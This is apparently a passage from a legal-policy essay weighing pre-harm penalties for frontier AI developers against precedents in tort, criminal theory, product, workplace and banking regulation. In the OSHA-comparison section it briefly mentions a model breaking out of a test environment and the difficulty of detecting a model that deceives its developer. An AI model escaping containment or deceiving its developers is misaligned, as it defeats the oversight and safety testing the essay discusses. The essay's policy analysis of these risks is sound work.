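But the inspection fee is only part of the cost. Regulation also delays products, takes up engineers' time and can force companies to take precautions that do nothing. In the example, pre-harm enforcement is worthwhile as long as these costs, including the fee, total less than $700 million a year. That figure depends on the 1 in 1,000 chance, which nobody knows how to measure. If the precaution still removes nine tenths of the risk but the true chance is below about 1 in 4,500, the precaution is not worth $200 million even to society, and a regulator who insists on it is wasting money. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million can accept all of Shavell's reasoning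 and still oppose the duty.

### Mistakes by courts and regulators

Schwartzstein and Shleifer base a case for regulation on the fact that courts make mistakes, so their argument does not depend on companies being unable to pay. In their main example, a company is considering building a nuclear plant whose design may be safe or unsafe, and only the unsafe design needs an extra precaution. After an accident, the court can see whether the company took the precaution, but it may misjudge whether the design needed it. A company with a safe design can therefore lose a lawsuit for leaving out a precaution it didn't need, so some companies will decide not to build.

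A regulator can help by deciding in advance which designs are safe and limiting the later liability of companies that use them. This can work even if the regulator also makes mistakes. If it never passes an unsafe design, cleared companies should face no liability. If it sometimes does, their liability should depend on whether an unsafe design without the precaution would still do more good than harm. If it would not, the authors recommend reducing damages rather than eliminating them. They think full immunity might be efficient for vaccines but not for aeroplanes.

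This argument supports setting standards early, but it gives only limited support to the laws that California and New York have passed. Those laws add penalties without protecting developers from later lawsuits in return. They also create a new opportunity for error, because an enforcer can wrongly pursue a company that has had no accident, whereas courts can condemn a company only after an accident.

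The argument also assumes that society gains more from a company's activity than the company does, so that deterring the company is a loss. This is easy to believe for medical research, but for frontier AI it is one of the main points in dispute. Observer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. If Amodei is right, companies already have too much reason to press ahead, and a legal risk that slows them down may be useful even when courts apply the law clumsily.

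### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Some proposals would still penalise developers only after harm, but try to improve the incentives this creates. The best known is law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It addresses what Weil calls uninsurable risk, the risk of harm so large that no court could make the developer pay for it. A smaller accident will sometimes reveal such a risk first. In those cases, Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked, even if nobody at the company acted maliciously or recklessly.

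In the trillion-dollar example, the developer can pay only $50 billion, so it could not pay for $950 billion of the possible harm. At a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, that unpaid harm is an expected loss of $950 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also causes a minor accident about once every ten years, and the court adds $9.5 billion in punitive damages each time. The developer then expects to pay an average of $950 million a year in punitive damages, which equals the part of the risk it would otherwise have ignored. If the precaution also makes minor accidents ten times rarer, it saves the developer $855 million a year in punitive damages and $45 million in ordinary liability. The total, $900 million, is the precaution's full value to society, so the developer takes the precaution.

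The calculation works only if minor accidents are common enough. If they happened less than about once in 50 years, each award would have to exceed the $50 billion the developer can pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. The minor accidents must also share a cause with the catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer might fix whatever causes the small failures and leave the larger danger in place. A judge or jury would also have to estimate, during a lawsuit, the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which is the same estimate a regulator would need.

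American law is a further obstacle to punitive damages this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, an award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times that. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness. Legislators could remove that requirement by statute, but they could not override the constitutional limit.

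Even so, the proposal has an advantage over pre-harm penalties, because the court acts on evidence of a real failure rather than on missing paperwork. It might suit events like the Hugging Face attack, where ordinary compensation would be small compared with the danger the attack revealed.

### Making developers buy insurance

A state could also require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. An insurer that stands to lose billions has good reason to inspect its customer's safeguards and to charge more if they are poor. The insurer would then check safeguards before any harm, while the law could still wait for harm to happen. In the trillion-dollar example, a fully insured developer that took the precaution could see its premium fall by up to $900 million, so the $200 million would be worth spending. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken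 the precaution, the premium stays the same either way, and the insurance may even make the developer less careful.

Nobody sells this much cover, which is the larger difficulty. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, or 0.03 percent of $1 trillion, and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers are also withdrawing from some of the risk. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, though some now sell separate AI policies.

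Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 share registration that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to make their lists of risks as long and pessimistic as possible, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who calls such long lists common. But the warning is consistent with what OpenAI found when it sought insurance.

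The National Law Review compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, which began with gaps and exclusions and grew into a separate market. AI insurance may develop similarly for losses of a few billion dollars, and a legal requirement to insure could speed that up. Requiring developers to insure fully against a $1 trillion loss would amount to a ban on frontier models, because no developer could comply. Requiring them to buy whatever cover exists would give insurers a reason to check the safeguards against smaller accidents, but insurers would lose nothing more once the damage passed the policy limit.

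## Whether it is fair to punish a risk that hurt no one

Economists judge a penalty by the harm it prevents and the cost of enforcing it. A penalty could pass that test and still be unfair to whoever pays it. Philosophers and legal theorists have long argued about whether people who take a risk but hurt nobody deserve punishment, and how much. They mostly write about drivers and gunmen in criminal court, so not all of their objections apply to companies facing civil penalties.

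### The same carelessness, different results

In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, but if no child appears, he has only a little negligence to regret. He is equally negligent in both cases, and he cannot control whether a child runs into the road.

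Nagel calls this moral luck. People judge the driver partly on something outside his control, although they also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they cannot control. Nagel does not think we can give up either attitude. If we applied the belief about control consistently, it would excuse almost everything, because people do not choose the temperament and circumstances that make them careless. But even if an argument persuades us to ignore results, we return to our ordinary judgments as soon as it is over.

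Nagel therefore does not say which kind of law is fairer. Punishing only after harm fits the way people ordinarily blame each other, while punishing the breach itself fits the belief that people should be judged only for what they control. But the negligent driver who meets no child is at fault on either view, so moral luck matters more to the size of his penalty than to whether he should face one.

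In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, David Lewis looks for a reason to punish successful attempts more severely than failed ones. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, intending to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses, and the courts punish Dee far more severely, although the two were equally wicked and equally dangerous. The extra punishment does not separately deter success, because a gunman makes no separate decision about whether to hit. Lewis also considers success very unreliable evidence that Dee tried harder.

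Lewis then offers his own justification. He imagines a court that makes everyone who attempts murder draw a straw, and executes those who draw a short one. The odds match the risk to the victim, so a gunman whose shot had an 80 percent chance of killing draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Lewis next replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the gunman is executed if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, he treats the original crime as its own re-enactment, so the gunman is executed if the real victim died and otherwise serves a short prison sentence. This is the existing system, so Lewis concludes that it is exactly as just as drawing straws. He suspects that neither is just, but admits that he cannot explain why.

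Penalising companies only after someone is harmed works like Lewis's lottery. Suppose 100 companies omit a precaution, and each omission has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. If the state waits for a death and then collects $100 million from the company responsible, on average one company pays and 99 pay nothing. If it penalises the omission instead, it can collect $1 million from each company, and the expected penalty is the same. A defender of the lottery can say that it treats all the companies alike because they all face the same odds. Lewis thinks the defender has the better of the argument, but that the lottery is somehow still unjust.

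The lottery does have a practical advantage, because the crime itself automatically produces the right odds, whereas a court drawing straws has to estimate how large the risk was. A state that penalises risk directly has to judge the danger some other way.

Lewis's argument also covers only completed attempts. He sets aside preparation, where he thinks leniency might be easier to understand. Failing to take a precaution long before any danger arises may be closer to preparation than to a completed attempt.

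### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Some philosophers think that an offender whose risky act happens to injure no one has still harmed someone. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, tests this view on a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, no bullet fires, and the housemate never finds out. The woman has plainly done something wrong, but it is less clear that she has harmed anyone.

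Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that being put at risk is itself a harm. In Bowen's account of the argument, people want not to be at risk, and frustrating that desire makes them worse off. Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. He compares this to a man who hopes for snow so that he can ski. If it snows but he never skis, he gains nothing from getting what he hoped for. Likewise, someone who is put at risk but escapes injury has lost nothing that they wanted for its own sake. A few people may dislike risk in itself, but playing Russian roulette with someone is wrong whatever they prefer.

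John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) argues that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by reducing their autonomy. Someone who lays a trap removes the option of stepping there safely, even if nobody ever walks that way. On this view, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still narrowed the options of the people he endangered.

Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, objects that some risks have little to do with choice. A surgeon might leave a sponge inside a patient, where it could kill her at any moment. None of her choices is more dangerous than another, yet the surgeon has surely wronged her. An earlier review in Jotwell describes a stranger who secretly fires a revolver at a diner, but the chamber is empty. Once the moment has passed, the diner has all the options he had before, so it is unclear what he has lost. Bowen adds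 that a baby has no autonomy to lose, though endangering a baby is obviously wrong.

Bowen's most general objection applies however one explains why risk is a harm. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one person faces a 50 percent chance of it and another a 25 percent chance. If risk is a harm in proportion to its size, the first person suffers 50 units and the second 25, even if neither is shocked. If both are then shocked, their totals are 150 and 125, although they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock adds only 50 units for the first person and 75 for the second, which is just as strange.

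These objections make it hard to argue that risk is always a harm, but they do not show that ignoring it is harmless. Bowen himself thinks that the roulette player violates her housemate's rights. He suggests that people have a right to be safe, meaning that they could not easily have been hurt. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger of falling even if it never falls. Lewis assumes something similar in a footnote, where Dee violates his victim's rights not to be harmed and not to be endangered, while Dum violates only the second. If people have such a right, a state that penalises dangerous conduct is responding to a wrong.

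Whether anyone was harmed matters more in tort law. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often say tort law requires harm. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman argues that a risk alone does not set back anyone's interests and that courts should not award compensation for it. One can accept this argument and still support a civil penalty, because the penalty does not compensate anyone.

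### What the harm principle permits

Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, a state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) gives a milder version for criminal law. Feinberg argues that preventing harm to others is always a good reason to create an offence if no other method would work as well without doing more damage to other values. His principle can therefore support a law that prevents harm even if some people who break it cause none.

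Endangerment offences fit this version easily, and *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) describes penal codes as full of them. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state legislators, makes it an offence to recklessly do something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury.

Antony Duff and Sandra Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, point out that Feinberg and others often shift to a narrower principle, under which the conduct itself must be harmful or dangerous. Even this principle covers some conduct that endangers nobody. A driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road may find the road empty, but he did not know that it would be. He risked endangering someone, and his driving would still count as dangerous under English law. In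 Germany, someone who drives when too drunk to do so safely faces up to a year in prison, or up to five years if he endangers a person or valuable property.

The narrower principle is hard to reconcile with fixed limits. Suppose a driver knows from tests that she can drive safely with slightly more alcohol in her blood than the law allows. If she drives slightly over the limit, she breaks the law without creating or taking an unreasonable risk.

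Duff and Marshall think the state can still have good reason to punish the safe driver. It sets a fixed limit because drivers overrate their own ability, and because an exception for safe drivers would encourage dangerous ones to think they were exempt. Citizens have a duty to obey the limit if it is well designed to prevent harm and does not burden them unreasonably. The driver wrongs her fellow citizens by failing in that duty, even though she endangers none of them. Duff and Marshall treat this wrong as a reason to make the breach a crime, though other considerations might outweigh it.

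### The over-criminalisation critique

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), Douglas Husak is much less willing to punish such people. He argues that American legislators have created far too many crimes and proposes seven limits, which Green sets out in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*. For example, the state should punish only wrongful conduct, and no offence should reach further than its purpose requires. Husak gives the example of a law against eating doughnuts. People have only a minor interest in eating doughnuts but a serious interest in not being punished for it, so a reason that justifies a tax may be too weak to justify a criminal offence.

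Under fixed limits, blameless people can be punished, such as a driver who knows she can safely exceed the limit. Duff and Marshall report that Husak would allow such an offence only if more than half of the people who commit it cause harm or create an unjustified risk. He accepts that legislators cannot always exempt the rest, but thinks we should tolerate this reluctantly. Duff and Marshall consider letting good drivers earn an exemption by passing an advanced test. A good driver who exceeded the limit without having taken the test would still be breaking the rule, even if she drove safely.

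A second objection is that the offence may be only remotely connected to any injury. Duff and Marshall discuss an example from Andreas von Hirsch's work, in which someone leaves a gun in a car, where a thief might steal it and then shoot somebody. Some liberals would blame the owner for the shooting only if he had meant to help or encourage the thief. Others think that citizens have some duty not to make crimes easy. But people disagree about how much care this duty requires, so legislators have reason to write detailed rules on storing guns. Such rules make the duty clear enough to follow, but they can also make the law more likely to punish blameless owners, because they apply even to those whose guns were safe.

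Husak also rejects the idea that people deserve punishment simply for breaking the law, because a state could then justify punishing anything it chose to forbid. In *Overcriminalization*, a review of Husak's book, the legal philosopher John Gardner shares this worry but doubts that Husak's limits on wrongfulness and desert do much to address it. Whether someone deserves punishment for breaking a new rule depends on whether the rule was justified. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* raises the possibility that Husak's theory legitimises offences he opposes, since new British terrorism and money-laundering offences can satisfy his limits if they are seen as protecting potential victims.

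Gardner would ask whether the law actually prevents harm and does so proportionately. This test is harder to meet than one that requires only good intentions, because legislators can easily name a harm they want to prevent. Duff and Marshall's argument depends on a similar condition, since they do not claim that people have a general duty to obey badly designed rules. If a safety rule does not work, there is little case for punishing people who break it safely.

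### Dangerous breaches and missing paperwork

The objections have very different force against different breaches of the same set of rules. The table gives four examples involving a truck.

| Breach | Does it raise the risk? | Main objection to a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with brakes the owner knows are failing | Yes | Nobody was hurt |
| Skipping a required brake inspection | The owner does not know | The brakes may have been fine |
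| Exceeding a speed limit when the driver knows it is safe | No | It punishes a careful driver |
| Passing the inspection but losing the certificate | No | It punishes disobedience alone |

The owner who skips the inspection is like the driver at the blind corner. His brakes may work perfectly, but he has no right to assume so, and he cannot claim the excuse of someone who knows that she is safe. A company that skips a safety test is in the same position unless it has other good evidence that its product is safe. The objection that these rules punish blameless conduct is therefore weak against duties to investigate a danger, and stronger against fixed limits that apply to people who have already investigated it.

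Rules about certificates and records are harder to defend, since losing a document hurts nobody. Duff and Marshall defend them as a way to make other rules easier to enforce, as long as the burden is reasonable. An inspector who finds no certificate cannot easily tell a careful owner from a careless one. Duff and Marshall would generally require the offender to have been at least negligent about breaking the rule, which protects someone who lost the certificate through no fault of their own. They also argue that a sentence for breaking a rule should reflect actual danger only if the court has proof of it. By the same reasoning, a large penalty for a missing record would require evidence of actual danger.

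A forged certificate is different. The owner has deceived people who rely on it, which is wrong whether or not a regulation forbids it.

### Companies and civil penalties

Husak's limits are strict because criminal punishment combines hard treatment with public condemnation. A civil penalty cannot include prison and usually carries less stigma. Duff and Marshall say that a state can regulate conduct without declaring it wrong, so the wrongfulness requirement applies to crimes and not to regulation as such. German law has a separate category of regulatory offences, *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, whose sanctions some theorists regard as penalties rather than punishments. The objection that a company does not deserve condemnation for a harmless breach is therefore much weaker if the sanction is a modest civil penalty.

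However, calling a penalty civil is not enough to make it fair. The European Court of Human Rights has held, in cases including *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), that a charge can be criminal even if the state classifies it otherwise. A civil penalty large enough to ruin a company, imposed with a public finding of serious wrongdoing, would raise many of the same concerns as a criminal fine.

It also matters that the defendant is a company. Husak worries that ordinary people cannot keep track of all the criminal laws that apply to them. A large company can hire lawyers to keep track, though it may still not foresee what a vague duty requires. A company also cannot be imprisoned or feel guilt. But its owners, and perhaps its workers and customers, ultimately pay the fine, and most of them had no part in the breach.

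Simons suggests that condemning a risk may be too restrictive when people impose similar risks on each other and widely share the benefits, as many drivers do. People living near a factory usually bear its danger without endangering the company in return, so it seems fairer to make the company take precautions it would rather avoid.

Luck also affects companies unevenly. A delivery company with badly trained drivers has enough crashes that penalties imposed only after harm roughly match its carelessness. A company that runs one small risk of an enormous disaster is more like Nagel's single driver. It will probably pay nothing, while an equally careless competitor may be ruined. Lewis's worry about lotteries is strongest in that case, and penalising the breach itself reduces the role of luck.

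Other objections apply to civil penalties as well as to criminal ones. Mill's principle covers every kind of coercion, and Gardner would require any law, criminal or not, to prevent harm in proportion to its burdens. Officials can also use a long list of minor duties to single out a company they dislike for other reasons, which is one of Husak's main complaints about criminal law. Civil penalties may make this easier, because the state usually has to prove less to impose one than to secure a conviction.

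## Precedents in product and workplace safety

Many safety laws already penalise companies for breaches that hurt nobody. In the United States, a drug company can break the law by making sound tablets in a badly run factory. In Britain, the Science Museum committed an offence because dangerous bacteria were growing in its cooling towers, although nobody had fallen ill from them. These laws show that courts can handle pre-harm enforcement. But they mostly deal with hazards that people understand, in industries that have settled engineering practice and government inspectors. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

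### Sound drugs from a badly run factory

The U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* treats a drug as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to "current good manufacturing practice". A separate clause covers drugs that contain filth, so a batch made in breach of the manufacturing standard is illegal to sell even if it passes every laboratory test.

Many quality tests destroy the tablet, so a drug factory can only test a sample. If workers don't clean the machines between batches, good results from a few hundred tablets reveal little about the other million. Much of the evidence that the untested tablets are sound comes from how the factory made them.

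The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories, and the Justice Department takes companies to court, where a judge can order drugs seized or production halted. In 2002 the drug maker Schering-Plough agreed to pay $500 million after 13 FDA inspections found poor manufacturing practice at four plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico. Selling an adulterated drug is also a crime, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent for a first offence, but they use this power sparingly. TRAC's *Prohibited acts* counts 32 prosecutions and 44 convictions in the 2026 fiscal year up to May, under a section that also covers food, medical devices and cosmetics.

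Managers can be personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. government charged Acme Markets, a national food chain, and its president, John Park, with exposing food in a Baltimore warehouse to rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park admitted that he was responsible for sanitary conditions but said that he had delegated the work to dependable subordinates. The FDA had already written to him about similar problems at another warehouse. A jury convicted him, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The government had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

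The case concerned food, but the same list of prohibited acts covers drugs. If a similar rule applied to AI, the chief executive in the invented blackout example could be liable for the skipped test even if they had not known about it.

### A recognised hazard with a workable remedy

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace safety law through detailed standards and a general duty clause. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. Congress intended it to cover hazards that no standard addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*.

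OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, which instructs the agency's inspectors, lists four things the agency has to prove under the clause:

1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its own employees were exposed.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard, or it was too obvious to miss.
3. The hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
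4. A feasible and useful method of correcting it existed.

An injury can help prove the third point, but the agency does not need one. A worker standing at the edge of an unguarded floor 25 feet up is enough, because a fall would probably kill or seriously injure him. In one case on Justia, the government cited Kelly-Springfield for a serious violation of the clause after a dust collector exploded at a tyre plant, although no one was hurt.

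The maximum penalty is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, according to OSHA. Employers can contest a citation before an independent tribunal, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, and then in a federal appeals court. Those courts have limited how penalties add up. After a fertiliser plant exploded in 1992, the government tried to fine its owner, Arcadian, separately for each worker exposed to the hazard. The appeals court held that the general duty clause allows one violation per hazard, however many workers face it, according to the judgment on FindLaw.

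The best-known case under the clause did follow a death. In 2010 a killer whale killed a trainer during a performance at SeaWorld in Florida. OSHRC's *SeaWorld of Florida LLC* records a penalty of only $7,000 for the general duty violation. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit (2014) upheld the finding that working so close to the whales was a recognised hazard and that the government's remedies, such as barriers and minimum distances, were feasible. SeaWorld's safety precautions counted against it because they showed that it knew the whales were dangerous. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the agency should not regulate the risks that are part of a sport or show. A later proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would narrow the clause for inherently risky professional activities.

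Small penalties can lead to broad changes. In January 2023 OSHA cited Amazon under the general duty clause for exposing workers at three warehouses to ergonomic hazards (Department of Labor, *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*). Amazon later settled this and related cases for $145,000, but the other terms probably mattered more to the company. The Department of Labor obtained a company-wide ergonomics plan, meetings twice a year to review injury data, and the right to inspect if Amazon broke the agreement.

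### Bacteria in a cooling tower

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, inspects workplaces and prosecutes breaches. Companies face unlimited fines, and individuals can go to prison for up to two years. Directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or it happened through their neglect.

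In the Science Museum case, the Court of Appeal held in 1993 that "risks" means a possibility of danger. The museum faced charges in 1989 after an inspection of its water cooling plant (Hansard, 1989). The cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, but the museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the museum's narrower reading would make the Act much harder to enforce and would defeat its purpose of protecting the public.

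A more recent case led to a large fine even though no resident fell ill. In 2018, all 44 water samples from a sheltered housing scheme run by Sanctuary Housing in Birkenhead tested positive for legionella. The company wrote to its elderly residents about repairs but did not tell them to stop using their showers. In October 2024, a court fined the company £900,000, according to HSE's *Residents put at risk of deadly disease as company fined £900k*.

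The prosecution does not have to prove that a risk was foreseeable. In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), a nine-year-old boy reached through a gap beside an electric gate, pressed the button that opened it, and died when the gate crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had installed the electrical parts, partly because he thought the risk too remote. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that the risk only had to be more than trivial or fanciful and that the prosecution did not have to prove that the company had caused the accident.

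However, that judgment also quotes an earlier ruling that cases without an accident need more evidence. An injury is usually sufficient evidence by itself. Without one, the prosecutor has to identify the particular risk and show how the company breached its duty.

Once the prosecution has proved exposure to a risk, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A jury can therefore convict a company even if it has a reasonable doubt about that question, which is unusual in criminal law. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) rejected a challenge to the rule from a nursing home whose resident had died from scalding bathwater. It followed earlier decisions that had found the rule proportionate, partly because the company knows what it did and why, and in a complicated case may be the only party with the relevant expertise.

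### Keeping quiet about a defect

Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers and sellers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission's rules generally give them 24 hours once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect exists. Failing to report is itself a violation, so a company can owe a penalty even if the defect never injures anyone.

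The commission can seek civil penalties of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, under limits set in 2022. The violation must be "knowing", but the Act also treats a company as knowing what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care.

In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), a company had sold juicers that could shatter in use and throw out pieces of plastic and metal. It received more than twenty complaints before it reported the problem. A court ordered it to pay $300,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the penalty. The company argued that its failure to report was a single violation, but the appeals court counted each juicer as a separate violation, the opposite of the approach in *Arcadian*.

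Managers can also be prosecuted for not reporting a dangerous product. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of the appliance company Gree USA of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire.

### Whether frontier AI has the same foundations

Frontier AI already has recognised hazards, at least by OSHA's test. The agency's manual lets inspectors use a company's internal memos, safety rules and known near misses as evidence that it recognised a danger. A developer's safety plan would be the same kind of evidence. Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer could easily deny knowing that a model might break out of a test environment.

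AI developers know much less than employers do about how likely the worst outcomes are. Legionella had killed people elsewhere long before inspectors found it at the Science Museum, so the court did not need to speculate about the harm it could cause. No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes, and a judge might find some predictions of one fanciful.

OSHA's method avoids part of this difficulty. OSHA decides whether a violation is serious by how bad an accident would be, not how likely it is. Likelihood affects the size of the penalty instead. The danger does not have to be imminent either. In one of the manual's examples, a confined space contains enough gas to explode. If nothing could ever ignite the gas, there is no violation, but there may be one if the employer has not done enough to keep sparks out. A model that can break into a power grid is like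 the gas, and a gang looking for a target is like the spark. An enforcer using this approach would not have to wait for the gang to choose a target, whereas it might have to under SB 1047's requirement of imminent risk.

AI's lack of settled engineering practice is a bigger gap. Oil refining is more than a century old and has many published technical codes, yet OSHA struggled to prove what good practice was at a refinery run by BP-Husky. The agency's rule on dangerous chemicals set a goal and relied on accepted engineering practice to fill in the details. OSHA alleged 65 violations in a single wilful citation and proposed a penalty of $2.87 million. A judge rejected nearly all of them and cut the penalty to $35,000, as EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* reports. OSHRC then reviewed 56 items, covering matters such as pressure relief equipment and the location of buildings. It threw out 54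 because the government had not proved its basic case, and set a penalty of $7,000 for the other two.

A regulator would probably do worse with a rule that only required good practice in AI testing. Experts do not agree on how to tell whether a model will deceive its developer, so both sides in a dispute could find a credible expert to support them. It would be easier to judge whether a developer had protected its model weights, because the regulator could rely on established computer security methods.

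The drug rules also depend on prior approval of the product, which AI lacks. The FDA normally approves a new prescription drug before the company sells it, and good manufacturing practice then ensures that each batch matches the approved product. A frontier developer can easily make identical copies of its model, but no regulator has approved the original, which may be dangerous.

California also has no inspectors routinely checking developers' labs, although Newsom's September 2026 order told agencies to consider placing inspectors there. An inspector could check whether a test took place and read the results. But a dangerous ability in a model may show up only after weeks of specialist work, whereas an inspector can see an unguarded floor or sample a water tank.

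| Regime | What it relies on most | Whether frontier AI has it | What could transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing | An approved product, manufacturing rules and factory inspections | Mostly not | Penalising an unsafe process even if the product is sound |
| US workplaces | A recognised hazard and a feasible remedy | Many recognised hazards, but remedies for only some | Using a company's own records to prove that it knew |
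| British section 3 | A risk that the prosecutor can identify | Yes, if testing has revealed a dangerous ability | Protecting outsiders, and making the company show it could not reasonably have done more |
| US consumer products | Information about defects that reaches the company | Yes, if the developer tests and monitors its models | Penalising silence before anyone is hurt |

### What an AI law could borrow

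The principle behind the drug rules applies well to AI, though the detailed rules do not. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the things people will ask a model to do, so the care taken in building and testing it is part of the evidence that it is safe. SB 53 already follows this principle when it penalises a developer for ignoring its own plan. The Park rule could apply too, since a chief executive can make sure a promised test takes place even if nobody knows what it will find. The rule would be much harsher if it made executives answer for a dangerous ability that no known test could have revealed.

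The general duty clause is less suited to penalising a skipped test. Under OSHA's manual, inspectors must cite the hazard and never the lack of a particular precaution, so that employers can choose their own remedy. In the hypothetical case, the hazard is a model on sale that can attack a power grid. If nobody has tested the model, the state would first have to prove that the model can do this. The clause also protects only the employer's own staff, and most of the people an AI model could hurt do not work for its developer.

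OSHA's rules on evidence would be useful, but they could discourage honesty, because a developer that writes down its worries gives the state proof that it recognised a danger. OSHA reduces this problem by also accepting proof that the industry recognised the hazard, including expert statements and the precautions that competitors take. A developer that avoided looking for a well-known danger could not plead ignorance.

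Requiring a feasible remedy would protect developers from impossible demands, but it would also excuse a company whose model had a dangerous flaw that nobody knew how to fix. In that case, the sensible precaution might be to keep the model off the market. SB 1047 dealt with this by prohibiting release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and an AI version of the general duty clause would need a similar rule.

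Section 3 fits AI better because it protects the public. Its burden of proof also suits an industry in which the developer often knows far more than the state. If the company in the invented case had run the test and learned that its model could break into the grid, a prosecutor under a similar law could point to that ability and to the weak safeguards around it. The company would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. But if the company had skipped the test, the prosecutor might be unable to identify the risk. Britain fills this gap with separate regulations that require employers to assess risks, and an AI law would need a similar duty.

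The consumer-product rule needs the fewest new institutions and procedures, because it relies on companies to report their own problems and SB 53 already requires developers to report some incidents. SB 53 mostly requires those reports after harm has occurred. Under a rule modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Act, a developer would also have to report a serious flaw in a safeguard before anyone exploited it, such as a flaw that reliably lets users get a model's help with a biological weapon.

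A reporting duty works badly on its own, though, because a company that does not look for flaws has little to report. In the hypothetical case, the company that skipped its test could truthfully say it knew of no defect. The state might argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test, but it would still have to prove what the test would have found.

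## Precedents in banking, accounting and data security

American law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and to run a programme for detecting them, so a bank that never checks is already in breach. Listed companies have a comparable duty to maintain accounting controls, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a general law on unfair business practices to demand decent data security. These regimes are a closer precedent for AI safety plans than factory and workplace rules are, because under them the state judges a company's internal programme.

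### Anti-money-laundering programmes

The Bank Secrecy Act requires every American bank to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, can penalise a bank that does not. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) lists five required parts of a programme: internal controls, independent testing, an officer in charge, staff training, and procedures for understanding customers and monitoring what they do. Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more.

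The bank's board must appoint an officer and give that person the authority, independence and resources to do the job. An AI law that only required developers to name a head of safety would be much easier to satisfy.

FinCEN can impose small civil penalties for negligence, but its larger ones require a wilful violation. Recklessness counts as wilful, and FinCEN does not have to show that the bank knew it was breaking the law. A bank can also face a criminal fine of up to $500,000 for each day it lacks a working programme, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea*. None of these penalties requires proof that a criminal used the bank.

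### What TD Bank paid for

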